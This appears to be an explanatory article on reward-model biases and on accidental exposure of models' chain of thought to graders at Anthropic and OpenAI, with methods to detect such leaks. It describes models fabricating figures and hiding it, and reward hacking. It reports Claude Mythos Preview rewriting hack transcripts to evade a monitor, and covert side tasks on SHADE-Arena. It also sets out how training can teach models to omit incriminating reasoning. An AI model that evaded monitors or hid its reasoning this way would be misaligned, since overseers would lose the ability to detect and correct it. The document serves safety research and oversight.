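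Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to suggest the traits. One model reads sampled answers with their rewards and proposes features that might raise the score. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and the researchers keep the features that raise the reward but make answers worse according to a strong LLM judge. A model then proposes variations on those features, and the cycle repeats.

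They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on a leading test of reward models. The model favoured answers with three spaces between words on some topics. The search had started from a typo in one sampled answer, then moved to doubled words and finally to extra spaces. Another search led the researchers to test adding details about events that never happened. These details raised the average reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 16 percent of the time.

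The search found candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 candidates held up on new prompts. But the first step can propose only features that appear in the samples, and it works poorly for rare ones, so it could easily have missed goblins before training. Some of the biases the search finds may also be harmless. For example, a model that never writes triple spaces gets no reward for them.

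Other methods start from different material:

- Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every token in the vocabulary with a reward model. This covers rare words, but a word's score by itself may differ from its effect inside a long answer.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons for a reward model's choices in 50 pairs of answers. It keeps a reason only if the reward model disagreed with people about the pair and edits in both directions support the explanation.
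- *What's In My Human Feedback?* searches the preference data itself, before anyone trains a reward model on it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, even though earlier researchers had already studied these biases.

A simpler search needs only a pilot run. The team counts how often each word appears in answers from before and after the pilot, then reads examples of the words that have become much more common. This would produce many false alarms. With 50,000 words and a 1-in-1,000 chance of error for each, about 50 would stand out by luck. Others would be legitimate, as OpenAI judged most mentions of frogs in GPT-5.5's training data to be. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a separate count of the answers in which a phrase serves no purpose.

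Prime Intellect's experiment with secretly rewarded words suggests that the pilot may also end before a rare word becomes common. The team should therefore look for words whose use is multiplying, even if they are still rare.

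## Reward code that read the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour that is hidden in its answer. For example, a model might reason that it can't open a spreadsheet and will make up the figures, then present them in its answer without saying they are invented. Developers can monitor the reasoning for such admissions. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

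OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought is informative. Reinforcement learning favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text contains steps the model actually uses. Training also doesn't penalise the model for anything it writes there, but only if the reward ignores the chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to keep it out of the reward, but both later found that some of their graders had received it.

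Anthropic researchers took transcripts of reward hacks that a training monitor reliably detected and asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them to escape detection. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1 to 60 percent, but Anthropic would still have rated every hack a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's explanations, the model got about 40 percent of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. This suggests that a grader that penalises admissions in the chain of thought can teach a model to leave them out, since training also consists of many attempts with feedback.

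### Why the scores still look right

Suppose an LLM judge grades summaries of a sales spreadsheet. Two rollouts end with the same summary, which contains an invented figure. Only one rollout's reasoning includes an admission that the figure is a guess. A judge that sees only the summaries gives both rollouts 0.8. A judge that also sees the reasoning gives 0.3 to the rollout with the admission and 0.8 to the other.

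The 0.3 is the more accurate score, so comparing the judge's scores with experts' scores could make the faulty set-up look better than the correct one. But the model invented the figure in both rollouts, and training now favours the one whose reasoning doesn't admit it. The model learns to omit the admission, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads its reasoning.

Unit tests can easily miss this fault because they usually bypass the code that contains it, which turns a rollout into the grader's input. The grader itself may score every answer correctly.

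Some leaks are harmless. For example, a program that only runs tests on the model's code will give the same score whether or not it receives the reasoning. Checks therefore have to distinguish between a grader that merely receives the reasoning and one whose score changes because of it.

### Anthropic's repeated leaks

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The episodes came from computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, whose scores can depend on how a text is worded. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

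Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports earlier cases. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the older Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this.

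Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first error in Opus 4.6. It suspects that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours' work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Redwood is guessing about Anthropic's internal process from outside, but the specification that Anthropic introduced during its month-long freeze does include safeguards against exposing the reasoning to graders.

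Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave new estimates, which thezvi quotes:

| Model | Share of episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8 percent, possibly because the later estimate counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. All the new figures are lower bounds. Anthropic said it had previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more.

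In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being noticed, its success rate among transcripts with long chains of thought was 3.8 percent, up from about zero for earlier models. On a similar test based on Anthropic's internal work, it did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. When researchers paraphrased its reasoning on mathematics problems, it did just as well, so it wasn't relying on a hidden code in the wording.

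According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded by August that the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result alone is weak evidence of this damage, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model may be better at keeping secrets even without a leak.

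Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. Redwood accepts that Anthropic didn't rest much of its safety case on this method, and doesn't treat the leaks as typical of the company's safety work. However, the August report argues that risk is low partly because Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and some of the evidence is that they struggle to keep secrets out of their reasoning. A leak that teaches a model to omit things from its reasoning could weaken that argument. Thezvi points out that if the claim about covert action failed, many of the report's other claims would too.

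### OpenAI's scan of its past training

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built an automated system to detect such mistakes, scanned its past training runs, and found LLM judges that could read the chain of thought.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The faulty grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts.

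OpenAI concluded that the fault was unlikely to have done much damage. It found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. A monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected part of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the monitor's ability.

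The measure, g-mean², comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, who warn that changes in training could make reasoning harder to monitor. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of misbehaviour and clears 95 percent of good behaviour scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

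Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. It judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. For example, if two graders with different prompts disagree 3 percent of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1 percent of the scores.

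Even if the reasoning changed the score in only 1 percent of affected rollouts, the effect could matter in a large training run. Redwood supposes that the run used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 percent of those were in affected rollouts, the reasoning would have influenced the reward on 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the actual size of the run, which is commercially sensitive.

Redwood also describes a scenario that both of OpenAI's tests would miss. In it, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, or about 15 in every million rollouts overall, and the grader marks it down only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while its other reasoning stayed the same, so the monitoring score wouldn't change. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood estimated a chance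 of perhaps 3 percent that the fault had suppressed evidence of this general kind.

OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately let the reward depend on the reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Redwood found these results convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Redwood suggested repeating the experiments for rare admissions, because those might disappear sooner.

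### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood proposes a direct test for influence, which a team can run on any finished rollout:

1. Keep the answer, the files and everything else the grader is supposed to see.
2. Replace the chain of thought with different text.
3. Grade both versions and compare the scores.

If the grader is a program that always gives the same score for the same input, any difference reveals a leak. An LLM judge's scores vary even when the input doesn't change, so the team has to compare averages. Suppose repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 rollouts, each graded once in each version, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.014, and the test would usually detect a shift of 0.04. Detecting a shift of 0.004 would take about 10,000 rollouts.

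The replacement text matters as much as the number of rollouts. Swapping one ordinary calculation for another won't change the score if the judge responds only to admissions of cheating. In the spreadsheet example, the tester should add a sentence admitting that the figure is invented, because a judge that reads it will probably lower the score. A team worried about Redwood's scenario could insert a statement about wanting power instead of waiting for the 15 rollouts in a million that contain one.

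Practitioners can run this test on rollouts from the starting model before training begins. It needs to go through the same software as training, because calling the grader directly would bypass the code where the leak occurs.

### Reading 100 grader inputs

A simpler check is for a person to read exactly what the grader receives. Redwood argues that reading 100 random inputs would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8 percent error, provided the reader knew that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. If a share p of the inputs contains leaked reasoning, the chance that 100 random inputs include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰:

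| Share of inputs with a leak | Chance that 100 inputs show none | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 6% | 110 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| 0.2% | 82% | About 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

A reviewer who read for an hour or two would therefore almost certainly have caught the error in Mythos Preview and missed the earlier one in Opus 4.6. Redwood notes that a rare leak near the end of training may still affect the model's behaviour, so some of the sample should come from that period.

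Sampling by environment is more efficient because a coding mistake in an environment often affects every rollout in it. Suppose one of a lab's 1,000 environments always leaks and supplies 0.01 percent of the rollouts. Reading one input from each environment is certain to include a leak, whereas random sampling would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of including one.

A program could also search every input for long passages copied from the chain of thought. It would find leaks that a small sample misses, but not reasoning summarized in different words. It would also raise false alarms when the model repeats part of its reasoning in its answer.

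### Withholding the reasoning by default

Anthropic's remedies include hiding the reasoning from graders by default and adding tripwires that raise an alarm if graders receive it, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that the new controls are meant to reduce leaks to below 0.1 percent of episodes.

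A specification can require the training software to remove the chain of thought before any team's reward code runs. This protects teams that forget about the problem. It also covers rare environments and ones that nobody has built yet. Inspection works only on rollouts that already exist, and Redwood points out that a lab may not have a representative sample before its first training run.

Engineers still need to test the shared software, because reasoning can reach a grader by other routes, such as a log file that contains the whole rollout. They can insert a unique string into the reasoning and stop the run if the string appears in a grader's input. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly feeding such safeguards a known violation, because a safeguard that never raises an alarm may have been switched off. At Anthropic, a filter for biological risks failed to run on conversations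 with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting intended for internal testing had turned off both the filter's blocking and its logging.

But hiding the reasoning doesn't remove all pressure on it. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* reports that penalising something in a model's output can also make it disappear from the reasoning, since the same weights usually produce both. The researchers' remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings without hurting task performance.

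Redwood suspects that this kind of spillover affects Anthropic's models more than the accidental leaks did, partly because the models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to read. Repairing the grader may also come too late, because later models can learn from an earlier model's transcripts to leave things out, much as GPT-5.5 picked up its mentions of goblins. Anthropic acknowledged that it had filtered some of those transcripts with software that could read the reasoning.

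### What voluntary disclosure can show

These reports establish that the fault occurred at two leading labs and affected several generations of models at one of them. They don't show how common it is across the industry, because a lab that has never looked for leaks has none to report, while one with a good scanner may have many. Before May 2026, an outsider comparing public admissions would have concluded that Anthropic had this problem and OpenAI didn't.

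Reports can also miss failures that are happening while the company writes them. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, the contractor conversations had already gone unfiltered for nine months. In its August report, Anthropic describes only a sample of its safety failures, which it calls representative, and withholds one item entirely, so readers can't use the list to calculate how often failures occur.

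Outside review helps, but reviewers such as Jurkovic and colleagues have mostly depended on what the companies gave them. Redwood had more influence over OpenAI's account, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing it. Redwood still said that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking it.

To make the figures comparable, companies would have to publish how many grader inputs they examined, how they chose them, and how often their scanner finds leaks planted on purpose. Without those details, readers can learn little even from a lab's announcement that it found no leaks. A lab that read 100 random inputs and found no leaks could still be leaking reasoning in almost 3 percent of its episodes, about twice the share that OpenAI found for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
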